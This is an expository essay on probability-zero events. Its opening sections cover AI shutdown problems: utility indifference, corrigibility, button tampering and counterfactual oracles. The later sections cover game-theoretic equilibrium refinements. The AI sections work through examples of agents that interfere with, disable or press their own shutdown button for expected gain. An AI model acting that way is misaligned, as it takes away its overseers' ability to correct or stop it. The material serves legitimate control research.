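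The reply explains what the driver predicts, but not what the agent should believe when it receives the input. An agent that planned to refuse, and was sure the driver's predictions were perfect, could conclude that she had made a mistake or that it was inside her simulation. If she made a mistake, refusing saves the agent $1,000. If the agent is in the simulation, refusing makes the driver leave the real hitchhiker to die. An agent that cares about the real hitchhiker should pay if it gives the simulation a probability above 0.1 per cent. The agent's prior doesn't determine that probability, because the prior gave zero probability to receiving this input while planning to refuse.

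### Acting as if nobody will press the button

Some researchers have designed agents to act as if a possible event had probability zero. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines people guarding an AI system with explosives, which gives the system a reason to seize the detonator. Armstrong proposes adjusting the system's utility so that it does equally well whether or not the explosives go off.

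*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applies this to a shutdown button. The agent acts, learns whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. It has one utility function, N, for normal operation and another, S, that rewards shutting down.

An agent that switches from N to S when someone presses the button can still have a reason to prevent or cause the press. Suppose normal operation is worth 100, shutting down is worth 0, and the chance of a press is 1/2. The agent expects 50. If it can cut that chance to 1 per cent by giving up 10 of the value of normal operation, it expects 0.99 × 90 = 89.1, so it interferes with the button. If shutting down were worth 200, the agent would want to press the button itself.

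Utility indifference adds a correction to S that depends on the agent's first action a:

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a].

If the agent leaves the button alone, the correction is 100, and it gets 100 whether or not somebody presses the button. If it interferes, it gets 90 either way, so it leaves the button alone. In general, the value of each first action is E[N | no press, a], whatever the chance of a press. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent chooses its first action exactly as if it pursued N and was certain that nobody would press the button. If somebody does press it, the agent still shuts down, because the correction is the same for every second action.

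The agent's beliefs about the button don't change, though it acts as if they had. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call this "effective disbelief" in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. For example, an agent that gets the same reward whatever it bets if a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, like an agent that is certain of tails. The correction requires that pressing and not pressing the button both have positive probability. Armstrong warned that it could become 0/0 if the system worked out that one outcome was impossible, and suggested basing the event on a quantum measurement, whose probability would stay constant.

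### What an indifferent agent neglects

In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent writes software for construction machines and can make them stop when someone presses a shutdown button. Suppose that leaving out this feature gains 1 unit in normal operation but would do a million units of harm in a shutdown. An agent that assigns probability zero to a button press ignores that harm, so it has no reason to keep the button working.

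| Software | Value if nobody presses | Value of S after a press | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ignores the button | 101 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,101 | 101 |

The correction cancels the harm, so the agent writes software that ignores the button, however small the gain and however large the harm. This defect is hard to remove because an agent that acts exactly as if nobody will press the button can't also use any resources to prepare for a press. *Human Control* (2023) proves that indifference can produce obedience to shutdown instructions under some assumptions, including that the agent can still obey no matter what it did earlier and that its prior gives positive probability to every instruction a human might give.

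The agent may also press the button to avoid bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails, then "no press" implies heads, so building the arm is worth 10. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this, because the arm doesn't cause heads. Armstrong and O'Rourke limit effective disbelief to events whose probability the agent can't affect, but an agent can often affect whether someone presses its shutdown button.

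In *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), the agent can refuse any change to its goals, including a shutdown, without penalty. Its reward for each action is the value it predicts the action would have if it refused the change, plus a small bonus for accepting. Because it can simply refuse, it gains nothing by using resources to disable the shutdown button, and the bonus makes it accept the shutdown. Hudson also extends the method to agents that the agent creates. But an agent that always accepts never sees what happens when it refuses, so it needs some other source of evidence for its predictions about refusing.

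Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions how much of this machinery is necessary. A shutdown request is evidence that continuing could be dangerous, so an agent that cares about human preferences has a reason to comply. That is a good reason not to let an agent ignore the possibility of a request, but it assumes the agent already cares about human preferences, whereas Armstrong designed indifference for systems whose goals people don't fully understand.

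### Oracles that assume nobody will read the answer

An AI system that only answers questions, often called an oracle, can influence the events it predicts. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody will read its answer. Occasionally, a device hides the answer from everyone, which is called an erasure. Once the outcome is known, an automatic system rewards the oracle for accuracy. If people do see the answer, the reward is zero. The oracle's best answer is therefore E(F | erasure), the expected value of F, the quantity it is predicting, given that nobody reads the answer.

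They tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. A published prediction changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 and the oracle predicted 6, it made 7.8. An oracle trained to make its published predictions come true would have predicted 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6. Its error fell to zero for erased answers but not for published ones.

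Erasure must have positive probability. Otherwise the reward would always be zero and every answer would be equally good, as with a plan's response to a null observation. The users also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

Erasures make some answers useless, so designers have a reason to make erasures rare. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) takes this furthest by confining erasures to the model that the oracle uses for planning. The answers then depend on how well that model describes a world in which nobody reads them.

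Taylor has warned that conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead an agent to strange beliefs. Suppose an oracle assigns a one-in-a-million probability to being in a test where the designers erase every answer. The table shows the probability that it is in the test, given an erasure.

| Normal chance of erasure | Probability of the test, given erasure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
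| 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

If the normal chance of erasure is one in a billion, the oracle's answers describe the test almost entirely, even though it gives the test a very low probability. To keep the test's share below 1 per cent, the normal chance of erasure must be about a hundred times the test's prior probability. Designers could lower that prior instead, but Taylor expected that making an agent extremely confident in its ordinary model would soon cause strange behaviour too.

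Armstrong's explosives raise the same difficulty. If they are almost certain to work, an indifferent system plans for the rare case in which they fail. Even without strange hypotheses, that case may look nothing like normal operation, because people whose detonator had just failed would probably panic and try to turn the system off another way.

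## What may players believe after a move that equilibrium rules out?

Game theorists encounter null events whenever they check an equilibrium. To show that nobody gains by deviating, they must work out how the other players would respond to moves that have probability zero.

Game theorists usually draw a game with successive moves as a tree, called an extensive game. One player moves at each branching point, each branch is an action, and each endpoint gives every player a payoff. A player's strategy specifies one action for every point where that player might have to move, including points that the strategy itself prevents play from reaching. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies.

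### A threat that nobody tests

In an example from Bonanno's *Game Theory* (2015), a firm considers entering a market where another firm, the incumbent, has a monopoly. If the firm enters, the incumbent can share the market or start a price war. The table shows the entrant's profit and then the incumbent's, in millions of dollars.

| | Incumbent would share | Incumbent would fight |
|---|---|---|
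| Entrant enters | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Entrant stays out | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the entrant enters and the incumbent shares. In another, the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to fight if it enters. Against an incumbent that would fight, the entrant earns 1 by staying out and 0 by entering. The incumbent then earns 5 whichever response it plans, because entry has probability zero. If the entrant did enter, the incumbent would earn 2 by sharing and 0 by fighting, so planning to fight is a best response only because the entrant stays out.

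In 1965, Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single point and forms a complete game by itself. The incumbent's choice after entry is a subgame, and fighting is not the best choice there, so only the equilibrium in which the entrant enters and the incumbent shares is subgame perfect.

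Selten also described a chain store that faces a potential entrant in one town after another, with the same payoffs each time. Suppose there are two towns. If the second entrant comes in, the chain will share the market whatever it did in the first town, because it has no later entrant to deter. The second entrant knows this and comes in. Fighting the first entrant therefore earns the chain 0 + 2 = 2, while sharing both markets earns 2 + 2 = 4. Fighting would be worthwhile only if it kept the second entrant out, which would bring the total to 0 + 5 = 5. The first entrant can work this out too, so it also comes in.

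Reputation matters once entrants give positive probability to a kind of monopolist that always fights. A fight after entry then has positive probability, so later entrants can learn from it by Bayes' rule. In the model of *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2026), the last entrant gains k if the monopolist gives way and loses c if it fights. A normal monopolist gives way in the last period, because fighting lowers its payoff and brings no future benefit. The entrant therefore enters if it assigns a probability below k/(c + k) to the monopolist being the kind that always fights. With Bonanno's payoffs, the entrant gains or loses 1 by entering rather than staying out, so the threshold is 1/2.

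### When a player sees only part of the move

Subgame perfection works in the entry game because the incumbent knows exactly what has happened. Often a player knows less. An information set is a group of positions that the player to move can't tell apart.

Suppose player 1 chooses Out, Left or Right. Out ends the game and gives player 1 a payoff of 1. Otherwise, player 2 learns only that the move wasn't Out, and guesses whether it was Left or Right. Player 2 gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Player 1 gets 2 if player 2 guesses "Left" and 0 if player 2 guesses "Right", whether or not the guess is correct.

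In one equilibrium, player 1 chooses Left and player 2 guesses "Left". In another, player 1 chooses Out because player 2 would guess "Right". That threat is credible if player 2 would think Right is the more likely move. If player 2 would think Left is more likely, "Left" is the better guess, and player 1 should no longer choose Out. Whether player 1 should choose Out therefore depends on what player 2 would believe at an information set that is off-path, meaning that play reaches it with probability zero in the second equilibrium.

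Bayes' rule doesn't determine that belief, because Left and Right both have probability zero. Subgame perfection doesn't help either, since no subgame starts at an information set with two positions. Selten acknowledged in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1974) that the earlier definition left difficulties in the parts of a game that aren't reached.

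The new concept Selten introduced there relies on trembles, which are small probabilities of choosing a move by mistake. Suppose player 1 means to choose Out but chooses Left by mistake with probability a and Right with probability b. Player 2's belief in Left is then a/(a + b). As the trembles shrink to zero, the limit of this belief depends on their relative size, as it did for the coin that landed on neither face. Trembles of 3/n and 5/n give 3/8, and other sequences give every other value from 0 to 1, so trembles can justify either guess.

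### Which beliefs does each concept allow?

An assessment is a strategy for each player together with a belief at every information set. Most equilibrium concepts for these games require sequential rationality, meaning that from each information set onwards, the strategy of the player moving there is optimal given that player's belief and the other players' strategies. The concepts differ mainly in the beliefs they allow.

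The most permissive answer is weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which Bonanno calls weak sequential equilibrium. It requires Bayes' rule only at information sets that play reaches with positive probability, and allows any belief elsewhere. It still rules out an off-path action if the same alternative is better at every position in the information set, because no belief could justify that action.

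But it also lets players hold beliefs that contradict one another's strategies. In one of Bonanno's examples, player 1's strategy avoids a move c. After c, player 2 has a choice between d and e, and player 2's strategy is to choose e. Player 3 moves next without seeing player 2's choice, and may be certain that it was d, because c has probability zero and Bayes' rule therefore doesn't restrict player 3's belief. The resulting assessment isn't even subgame perfect.

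Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, excluded such beliefs by requiring consistency. An assessment with strategies σ and beliefs μ is consistent if there is a sequence of strategies σ₁, σ₂, … that meets three conditions:

1. Each σₙ gives every action positive probability.
2. Bayes' rule, applied to σₙ, gives beliefs μₙ at every information set.
3. As n grows, σₙ converges to σ and μₙ converges to μ.

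A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is both consistent and sequentially rational. In Bonanno's example, let cₙ and dₙ be the probabilities of c and d in the sequence. Player 3's belief that player 2 chose d is then

cₙdₙ / (cₙdₙ + cₙ(1 − dₙ)) = dₙ.

The probability of c cancels, and dₙ tends to zero, so player 3 must believe that player 2 chose e. Kreps and Wilson proved that every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect and that every finite game has one. In the guessing game, however, consistency allows any belief about Left and Right, because a strategy of choosing Out for certain doesn't determine which mistake is more likely.

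Selten's trembling-hand perfection is slightly stricter than sequential equilibrium. Each player's strategy must be a best response to the trembling strategies along the sequence, not only to their limit. Suppose Out is worth 2 to player 1 instead of 1. Left also earns 2 if player 2 is certain to guess "Left", so choosing Left and guessing "Left" is still a sequential equilibrium. But if player 2 has any chance of guessing "Right" by mistake, Left is worth less than 2 and player 1 should choose Out, so this equilibrium is not trembling-hand perfect. The two concepts differ here because the payoffs are exactly tied. Pimienta and Shen, in *On the Equivalence between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, conclude that they coincide in generic games, which roughly means all games except those with special payoffs like these.

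Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's 1991 perfect Bayesian equilibrium is stricter than the weak version but doesn't use trembles. After a surprise, players may form a new belief, but they must update it by Bayes' rule from then on. They also can't treat a player's deviation as evidence about facts that player doesn't know. For instance, if a seller who knows nothing about the buyer's savings asks an odd price, an onlooker shouldn't change their estimate of those savings.

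Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) write in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* that Fudenberg and Tirole constructed perfect Bayesian equilibrium only for a restricted class of games. Konicki and colleagues use a general definition that Bonanno proposed in 2011, based on the AGM theory of belief revision. This definition replaces trembles with a ranking of all positions in the game by plausibility. A strategy gives an action positive probability exactly when the action leads to a position as plausible as the one before. At each information set, the player gives positive probability to all of the most plausible positions and only to those. Bonanno's condition is weaker than consistency and easier to check, which makes it attractive for algorithms. In the guessing game it too permits any belief, because player 2 can rank Left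 above Right, below it, or level with it.

### Why everyone shares the same trembles

Kreps and Wilson's definition uses one sequence for the whole game, so beliefs at different information sets must be compatible with each other. In another of Bonanno's examples, a player whose strategy is to play *a* might deviate to *b*, *c* or *d*. The next player can't distinguish *b* from *c* and thinks them equally likely. A later player, who can't distinguish any of the three deviations, assigns probability 1/5 to *b* and 2/5 each to *c* and *d*.

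Play can reach the later player from b or c only if the next player makes a mistake, and that mistake is equally likely after b and after c. Play from c also requires one further move, which the strategies make certain. The later player must therefore also think b and c equally likely, so no sequence of trembles can produce 1/5 and 2/5. Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium would allow both players' beliefs, because both information sets are off-path.

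Players in such a sequence also tremble independently of one another, which limits beliefs even at a single information set. In an example from Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, each of four players has the strategy R, and a fifth learns that exactly two of them chose L instead. Let p₁₂ be the fifth player's probability that players 1 and 2 did so, and so on for the other pairs. With independent trembles,

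p₁₂ × p₃₄ = p₁₃ × p₂₄ = p₁₄ × p₂₃.

The fifth player may think all six pairs equally likely, or be certain that players 1 and 2 deviated. But an even split between "1 and 2" and "3 and 4" is inconsistent. Multiplying the probabilities of those two pairs gives 1/4, while the same product is zero for the other two ways of dividing the four players into pairs, and consistency requires all three products to be equal.

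A weaker concept, quasi-sequential equilibrium, keeps the trembles but lets players disagree about which deviations are likelier. *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* (2013) justifies this on the grounds that a player who observes a null event can attribute it to chance instead of to an opponent. That seems reasonable, because players who never see a deviation have no shared experience that would lead them to agree about which are likelier.

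### Prices that nobody charges

*The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2026) applies Kreps and Wilson's condition to a sale in which one side may know more than the other about the item's quality. In the simplest version, the seller names a price and the buyer accepts or refuses. The price may reveal what the seller knows, so the buyer must be able to interpret every possible price, including prices that no seller asks in equilibrium.

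Let ℓₙ(q | s) be the probability, at step n of the sequence, that a seller with information s asks the price q. If q is off-path, a buyer with information r must give s the probability

lim ℓₙ(q | s) P(s | r) / Σ ℓₙ(q | s′) P(s′ | r),

where the sum covers everything the seller might know. The same ℓₙ applies to every buyer. Suppose sellers of bad items ask an unused price by mistake three times as often as sellers of good ones. A buyer who thought good and bad equally likely now gives bad a probability of 75 per cent. A buyer with better news, who thought good three times as likely as bad, now gives bad 50 per cent. The ratio of three to one is arbitrary, but once it explains the first buyer's belief, it also determines the second's. Under weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the buyer with better news could become the more pessimistic of the two.

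In their first example, quality is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. Each side values the item at its quality multiplied by a personal taste between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, sellers who value their item at 1 or less ask at most 1.17. Those who value it between 1 and 1.91 all ask about 1.96, and the rest ask more. No seller asks a price between 1.17 and 1.96, and the buyer treats any such price as a sign of low quality. Since a low-quality item is worth at most 1 to anyone, a seller who asked 1.50 would never sell.

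If buyers instead took 1.50 as a sign of high quality, a quarter of them would pay it. A seller who values a low-quality item at 1 could then expect 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 1.50 = 1.125 from asking 1.50, compared with about 1.02 in equilibrium. The pessimistic interpretation removes this incentive. But it also prevents owners of good items from lowering their price to find more buyers, and traders realize only two-thirds of the possible gains from trade.

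To show that the interpretation is consistent, Durvasula and Roughgarden let mistakes by sellers with good news become negligible compared with mistakes by sellers with bad news. In the limit, a seller who sets a price unused in equilibrium has a bad item with probability 1. The definition of consistency allows this choice but gives no reason to think that owners of bad items are more likely to make mistakes.

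Pessimism can do much more damage. In their second example, quality is uniform between 0 and 1, tastes lie between 1/2 and 1, and the seller knows only whether quality is above a threshold t. In one equilibrium, the buyer takes any offer as a sign that quality is below t, so sellers with good news don't sell. Trade happens only when the news is bad, which has probability t, and average quality is then t/2, compared with 1/2 overall. The market therefore achieves at most t² of the possible gains, or 1 per cent if t is 0.1. The same market has other equilibria that achieve a fixed share of the gains however small t is.

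Durvasula and Roughgarden's main results hold for any off-path beliefs. However a buyer interprets a price, the buyer will value the item at no less than the seller's worst possible news would imply. If the seller has that news with probability π, and the distributions of quality and taste are well behaved, even the worst sequential equilibrium achieves at least π²/(4e) of the possible gains from trade, where e is about 2.718. When π is 0.1, this guarantees only about 0.09 per cent of the gains. The result requires sequential rationality. Without it, the buyer could threaten to refuse every price, and no trade would be a Nash equilibrium.

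### Being right under every belief

Milchtaich objects that sequential equilibrium lets theorists pick off-path beliefs almost as freely as they pick strategies. Theorists have to show that each strategy is a best response, but they don't have to justify the beliefs in this way. They also can't call an off-path belief a convention that players have learned, because play never reaches the point where players would use it.

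Milchtaich's alternative, agnostic sequential equilibrium, allows a player to rule out an action only if some other action does at least as well under every belief that fits the strategies. Those beliefs come from minimal explanations of how play reached an information set. An explanation is a set of probability-zero actions that could have led play there if players otherwise kept to their strategies. It is minimal if no smaller part of the set would be enough. Each minimal explanation gives one belief, which Milchtaich calls strongly consistent. In the guessing game, "player 1 chose Left" and "player 1 chose Right" are both minimal explanations, so player 2 has to consider two beliefs, one certain of Left and the other certain of Right.

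Milchtaich's main theorem is that a set of strategies is an agnostic sequential equilibrium exactly when it is a sequential equilibrium with every belief system consistent in Kreps and Wilson's sense. The proof shows that every strongly consistent belief is a limit of trembles, and that every limit of trembles is an average of strongly consistent beliefs. An action that is best under each of several beliefs is also best under any average of them. Agnostic sequential equilibrium therefore allows the same beliefs as sequential equilibrium, but strategies must be optimal under all of them instead of just one.

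The paper's leading example has the same structure as the guessing game. When Out is worth 1, the equilibrium in which player 1 stays out fails the test, because player 2's guess of "Right" would be wrong if player 1 had chosen Left. The equilibrium in which player 1 chooses Left and player 2 guesses "Left" passes, because play reaches player 2 and Bayes' rule determines the belief. If Out is worth more than 2, player 1 should always choose it. Player 2 then has no guess that is best under both possible beliefs, so no agnostic sequential equilibrium exists.

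Milchtaich deals with such cases by leaving some choices open. The solution is then a set of strategy combinations. Here it includes every combination in which player 1 chooses Out, whatever player 2 would guess. The prediction is still definite, because player 2 never has to guess. Such a solution always exists, but only because the set of all possible strategies, which gives no prediction, counts as one.

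In another example, a dollar is in a blue box or a yellow box with equal probability. Player 1 knows which box it is in and offers to sell this information to player 2, who may open one box. Player 2 earns an average of 50 cents by guessing and a dollar by knowing, so the information is worth 50 cents. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, player 1 can earn any amount from 0 to 50 cents. The price might be 10 cents because player 2 would take any other price as a sign that the dollar is in the blue box, and would open that box without paying.

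Under the agnostic version, player 1 earns exactly 50 cents. Suppose the price were 10 cents and player 1 asked for 30 instead. Paying would leave player 2 with 70 cents for certain. Opening either box without paying earns nothing if the dollar is in the other one, and tossing a coin to choose a box earns 50 cents on average. No alternative does at least as well as paying under both beliefs, so player 2 can't rule out paying, and player 1 can't rule out asking. The same argument applies to any price below 50 cents.

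Looking for the smallest explanation works less well with continuous quantities. In an example by Roger Myerson and Philip Reny, player 1 either has a device draw a number between 0 and 1 or chooses the number, and player 2 sees only the number. Each exact number has probability zero even when the device draws it. Under Milchtaich's rule, the only minimal explanation is that player 1 chose the number, so player 2 must believe this even if player 1's strategy is always to use the device. As with the bus that arrives after exactly 4 minutes, an event with probability zero has occurred although nobody did anything unexpected. Milchtaich suggests that the difficulty may come from the model, since people can read a real device only to finite precision.

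### Are trembles a reason to believe anything?

Many game theorists find the consistency condition hard to justify. Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, whom Bonanno quotes, called it "a rather opaque technical assumption", and Kreps and Wilson expressed doubts about it in their own paper. A player who has just seen a surprising move wants to know what caused it, but the condition refers only to a sequence of strategies that nobody is playing.

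Kreps and Ramey (1987) showed in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* that beliefs derived from trembles can't always be explained by a single alternative theory of what the opponents are doing, contrary to what Kreps and Wilson had claimed. In their example, chance decides whether player 1 or player 3 moves first. Player 2 moves second without knowing which of them went first, and the other moves last. Players 1 and 3 both plan to quit, so player 2 gets to move only if the first mover didn't quit. The equilibrium requires player 2 to believe that either of them could have moved first. A single theory can allow for both possibilities only if players 1 and 3 each sometimes carry on. But then the last mover might carry on too, whereas sequential rationality requires player 2 to assume that the last mover will quit.

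Player 2 can be unsure which of two theories is true, each with only one mistake in it. Kreps and Ramey proved that every consistent belief is an average of beliefs that each fit a single theory. Player 2's belief therefore makes sense as uncertainty about who made the mistake, although no single pair of strategies would produce it.

The formal systems for null events offer another reply. Elon Kohlberg and Philip Reny explained consistency in terms of relative probabilities, which compare how likely two events are even when both have probability zero. Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium*, call this a natural interpretation. On this reading, the sequence is only a way to write down the kind of beliefs found in Myerson's conditional probability systems, and it need not describe players who make fewer mistakes as n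 grows. If two mistakes have probabilities 3/n and 5/n, then given that one of them happened, the odds are three to five.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the limits have no meaning. It also shows that consistency assumes players agree about the relative likelihood of mistakes and treat one another's mistakes as independent. Independence is plausible for accidental slips but not for mistakes with a common cause. If players 1 and 2 in Milchtaich's example had read one set of instructions and players 3 and 4 another, a misprint in either set could explain why exactly two players deviated. The fifth player would then have good reason to divide belief between those two pairs, which consistency forbids.

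The reply doesn't explain why the odds should be three to five instead of five to three. Consistent beliefs depend only on the strategies and the structure of the game tree, not on the payoffs, so they don't reflect what a player might have hoped to gain by deviating.

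## Is a surprising move a mistake or a signal?

When a player sees a move that a rational opponent was certain not to make, they have to give up some assumption about that opponent. The opponent may be irrational. They may be rational but have different aims, information or expectations about how people will respond than the player assumed. Or they may have slipped while trying to do something else. The trembles used in sequential equilibrium model a surprising move as a slip, but many game theorists think players should look for a purpose behind it.

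### A game that should end at once

In *Epistemic foundations of game theory*, Bonanno (2012) analyses a short centipede game. Two players, here called Ann and Bob, take turns choosing whether to stop or carry on. Ann moves first and, if nobody has stopped, also moves last.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at her first move | 1 | 0 |
| Bob stops | 0 | 2 |
| Ann stops at her second move | 3 | 1 |
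| Nobody stops | 2 | 4 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end. Ann would stop at her second move, because she would get 3 instead of 2. Bob expects this, so he would stop and get 2 instead of 1. Ann expects that, so she stops at her first move and gets 1 instead of 0. Both would have done better if nobody had stopped.

Bob gets to choose only if Ann carries on, which, by the argument, a rational Ann who expects him to stop wouldn't do. The case for stopping at once therefore depends on what Bob would believe after a move that the argument rules out. Let q be the probability he would then give to her carrying on again. Carrying on is worth 4q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 3q to him, which is more than the 2 he gets by stopping if q is above 1/3. If Ann thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that he will carry on, her own first move is worth more than 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is what she gets by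 stopping, so it was rational after all.

Pacuit and Roy describe two ways Bob could explain Ann's surprising move in a similar game. Either she made a mistake, or she doubted that he was both rational and expecting her to make the best choice at the end. In both cases, it can't have been common knowledge that they were both rational.

### Aumann's theorem and Stalnaker's reply

Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction. Rationality is common knowledge when everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The theorem covers finite games in which players see all earlier moves and never face a tie between outcomes. Aumann counts players as rational if, at every point where they might have to move, including points that play never reaches, they know of no other strategy that would earn them more from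 there on.

*A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) gives the proof, which works back from the end of the game. Suppose common knowledge of rationality implies the backward-induction move at every later point. The player moving now knows this, so they also know that any other move would earn less. A rational player doesn't make a move they know to be worse, so they make the backward-induction move here too.

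Knowledge in this proof is always true and never changes. Bob knows what Ann would do at her second move, and he relies on that knowledge even when he considers a first move that he knows she won't make.

Stalnaker (1996), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, replied that players also need a policy for revising their beliefs after a surprise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* illustrates this with the same sequence of moves but different payoffs. Ann and Bob get 2 each if she stops at once, 1 each if he stops, nothing if she stops at her second move, and 3 each if nobody stops. By backward induction, both players should carry on at every move.

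But suppose Bob would take one bad move by Ann as a sign that she will make another. If she carried on, he would expect her to stop on her next turn and leave them both with nothing, so he would stop and get 1. Ann knows this, so she stops at once and gets 2. Each choice is best given what the player would believe when making it. All of this can be common knowledge, yet the players don't follow backward induction.

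Bob's beliefs may seem inconsistent, because he also knows that Ann would carry on if she reached her second move. Stalnaker answers with an example. Someone can believe that if Shakespeare hadn't written *Hamlet*, nobody would have. If they then learn that Shakespeare didn't write it, they will conclude that somebody else did, since the play exists. In the same way, Bob's belief about what Ann would do depends on his current view of her, and her surprising move would change that view.

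According to the tutorial, Halpern showed how both results can be correct. For each point in the game, Halpern's model adds a rule that picks the nearest situation in which play reaches that point. Stalnaker judges a player's choice by what the player would know in that situation, while Aumann judges it by what the player knows in the actual one. Stalnaker's standard seems more suitable when Bob actually has to move, because Ann's move has just refuted part of what he thought he knew.

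The problem is plainer when we replace knowledge with belief. In Bonanno's model of the first game, Bob is initially sure that Ann will stop at once. If she carries on, he becomes sure that she will do so again, so he carries on too, hoping to get 4. Ann foresees this, so she carries on, then stops at her second move and gets 3, leaving Bob with 1. Both players act rationally given their beliefs, and at the start it is common belief that both are rational. Common belief in rationality at the start is therefore not enough for backward induction, because it doesn't determine what Bob believes after he has been wrong.

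### Looking for a purpose

Stalnaker's *Belief revision in games* (1998) treats a player's policy for revising beliefs as part of what makes a choice rational. A player might regard a surprising move as a mistake with no bearing on later moves, or as a sign of what the opponent expects and will do next. Stalnaker writes, "The players must decide, but the theorists should not" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

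Forward induction is one such policy. A player who follows it interprets an opponent's moves as part of a rational strategy whenever possible. A small change to the earlier guessing game, in which player 1 can get a payoff of 1 by choosing Out, shows its effect. Suppose Left still earns player 1 a payoff of 2 if player 2 guesses "Left", but the payoff from Right is now at most 1/2, whatever player 2 guesses.

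Player 1 can still choose Out in a sequential equilibrium, because player 2 may attribute any other move to a tremble, believe it was Right, and guess "Right". But no rational player would choose Right, since Out always gives a higher payoff. Under forward induction, player 2 therefore infers that a player who didn't choose Out chose Left, and guesses "Left", so player 1 should choose Left and get 2.

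A charitable interpretation doesn't always help the player who moved. In the encyclopedia's example, Ann can leave with 2 or play on. If she plays on, she chooses left, which earns her 3 or 0, or right, which earns her 1 or 0, depending on what Bob does. Bob can infer that she chose left, because right would earn her less than leaving. His best reply to left gives her 0, so she does better to leave.

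### Beer or quiche

A player may also be unsure what kind of opponent they face. In 1987, In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a rule for such cases called the intuitive criterion. They illustrated it with a game in which one player chooses what to have for breakfast.

A newcomer to a town is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. Strong newcomers prefer beer for breakfast, and weak ones prefer quiche. A bully sees the breakfast and decides whether to fight. The bully gets 1 for fighting a weak newcomer or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise, so the bully does better by fighting only if the newcomer is more likely to be weak than strong. The newcomer gets 1 for eating the preferred breakfast and 2 for avoiding a fight.

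| Newcomer's breakfast | Bully doesn't fight | Bully fights |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 3 | 1 |
| Other | 2 | 0 |

In one equilibrium, both kinds of newcomer order quiche. The bully learns nothing from this and leaves them alone, but would fight anyone who ordered beer, taking it as a sign of weakness. Strong newcomers prefer beer, but they order quiche because it gets them 2, while beer and a fight would get them only 1. This is a sequential equilibrium because weak newcomers might order beer by mistake more often than strong ones.

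The intuitive criterion compares what each kind of newcomer gets in equilibrium with the most they could get from the breakfast nobody orders. A weak newcomer already gets 3 and could get at most 2 from beer. A strong one gets 2 and could get 3. Only a strong newcomer could gain from ordering beer, so the bully should conclude that anyone who orders it is strong, and not fight. Strong newcomers would then order beer, so the equilibrium fails the criterion.

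In another equilibrium, both kinds of newcomer order beer, and the bully would fight anyone who ordered quiche. Strong newcomers get 3 and could only lose by switching to quiche, while weak ones get 2 and could get 3 by switching if the bully didn't fight. An order of quiche therefore suggests weakness. This equilibrium passes the test because the bully already believes that.

A critic can object that the criterion leaves out the next step of the reasoning. Once strong newcomers order beer, the bully can infer that anyone who orders quiche is weak, so a weak newcomer can no longer count on getting 3 from quiche. Weak newcomers would then order beer too, because beer without a fight pays them 2 and quiche with a fight pays 1, and beer would no longer prove strength. The quiche equilibrium still fails, because 90 per cent of the beer drinkers would be strong and the bully would leave them alone.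 But the objection shows that the inference from beer to strength relies on the newcomer trusting the old equilibrium while departing from it.

### Rationality as a working hypothesis

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2001), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, describe these inferences in a common framework. A player strongly believes something if they are sure of it at the start and remain sure after every sequence of moves compatible with it. If h is a sequence of moves and E is an event, strong belief in E requires

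P(E | h) = 1 for every h that is compatible with E.

The player's beliefs form a conditional probability system, so these probabilities are defined even if the player was certain that h wouldn't happen. In the equivalent ranked list that Dominiak and colleagues describe, a player who strongly believes in an opponent's rationality tries every hypothesis in which the opponent is rational before any other. The intuitive criterion corresponds to strong belief in both the newcomer's rationality and the proposed equilibrium path.

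A move is consistent with rationality if it is part of a plan that would be best under some belief. Battigalli and Siniscalchi use a model that contains every possible set of beliefs about the other players, so that they don't leave out a belief that would make the move rational.

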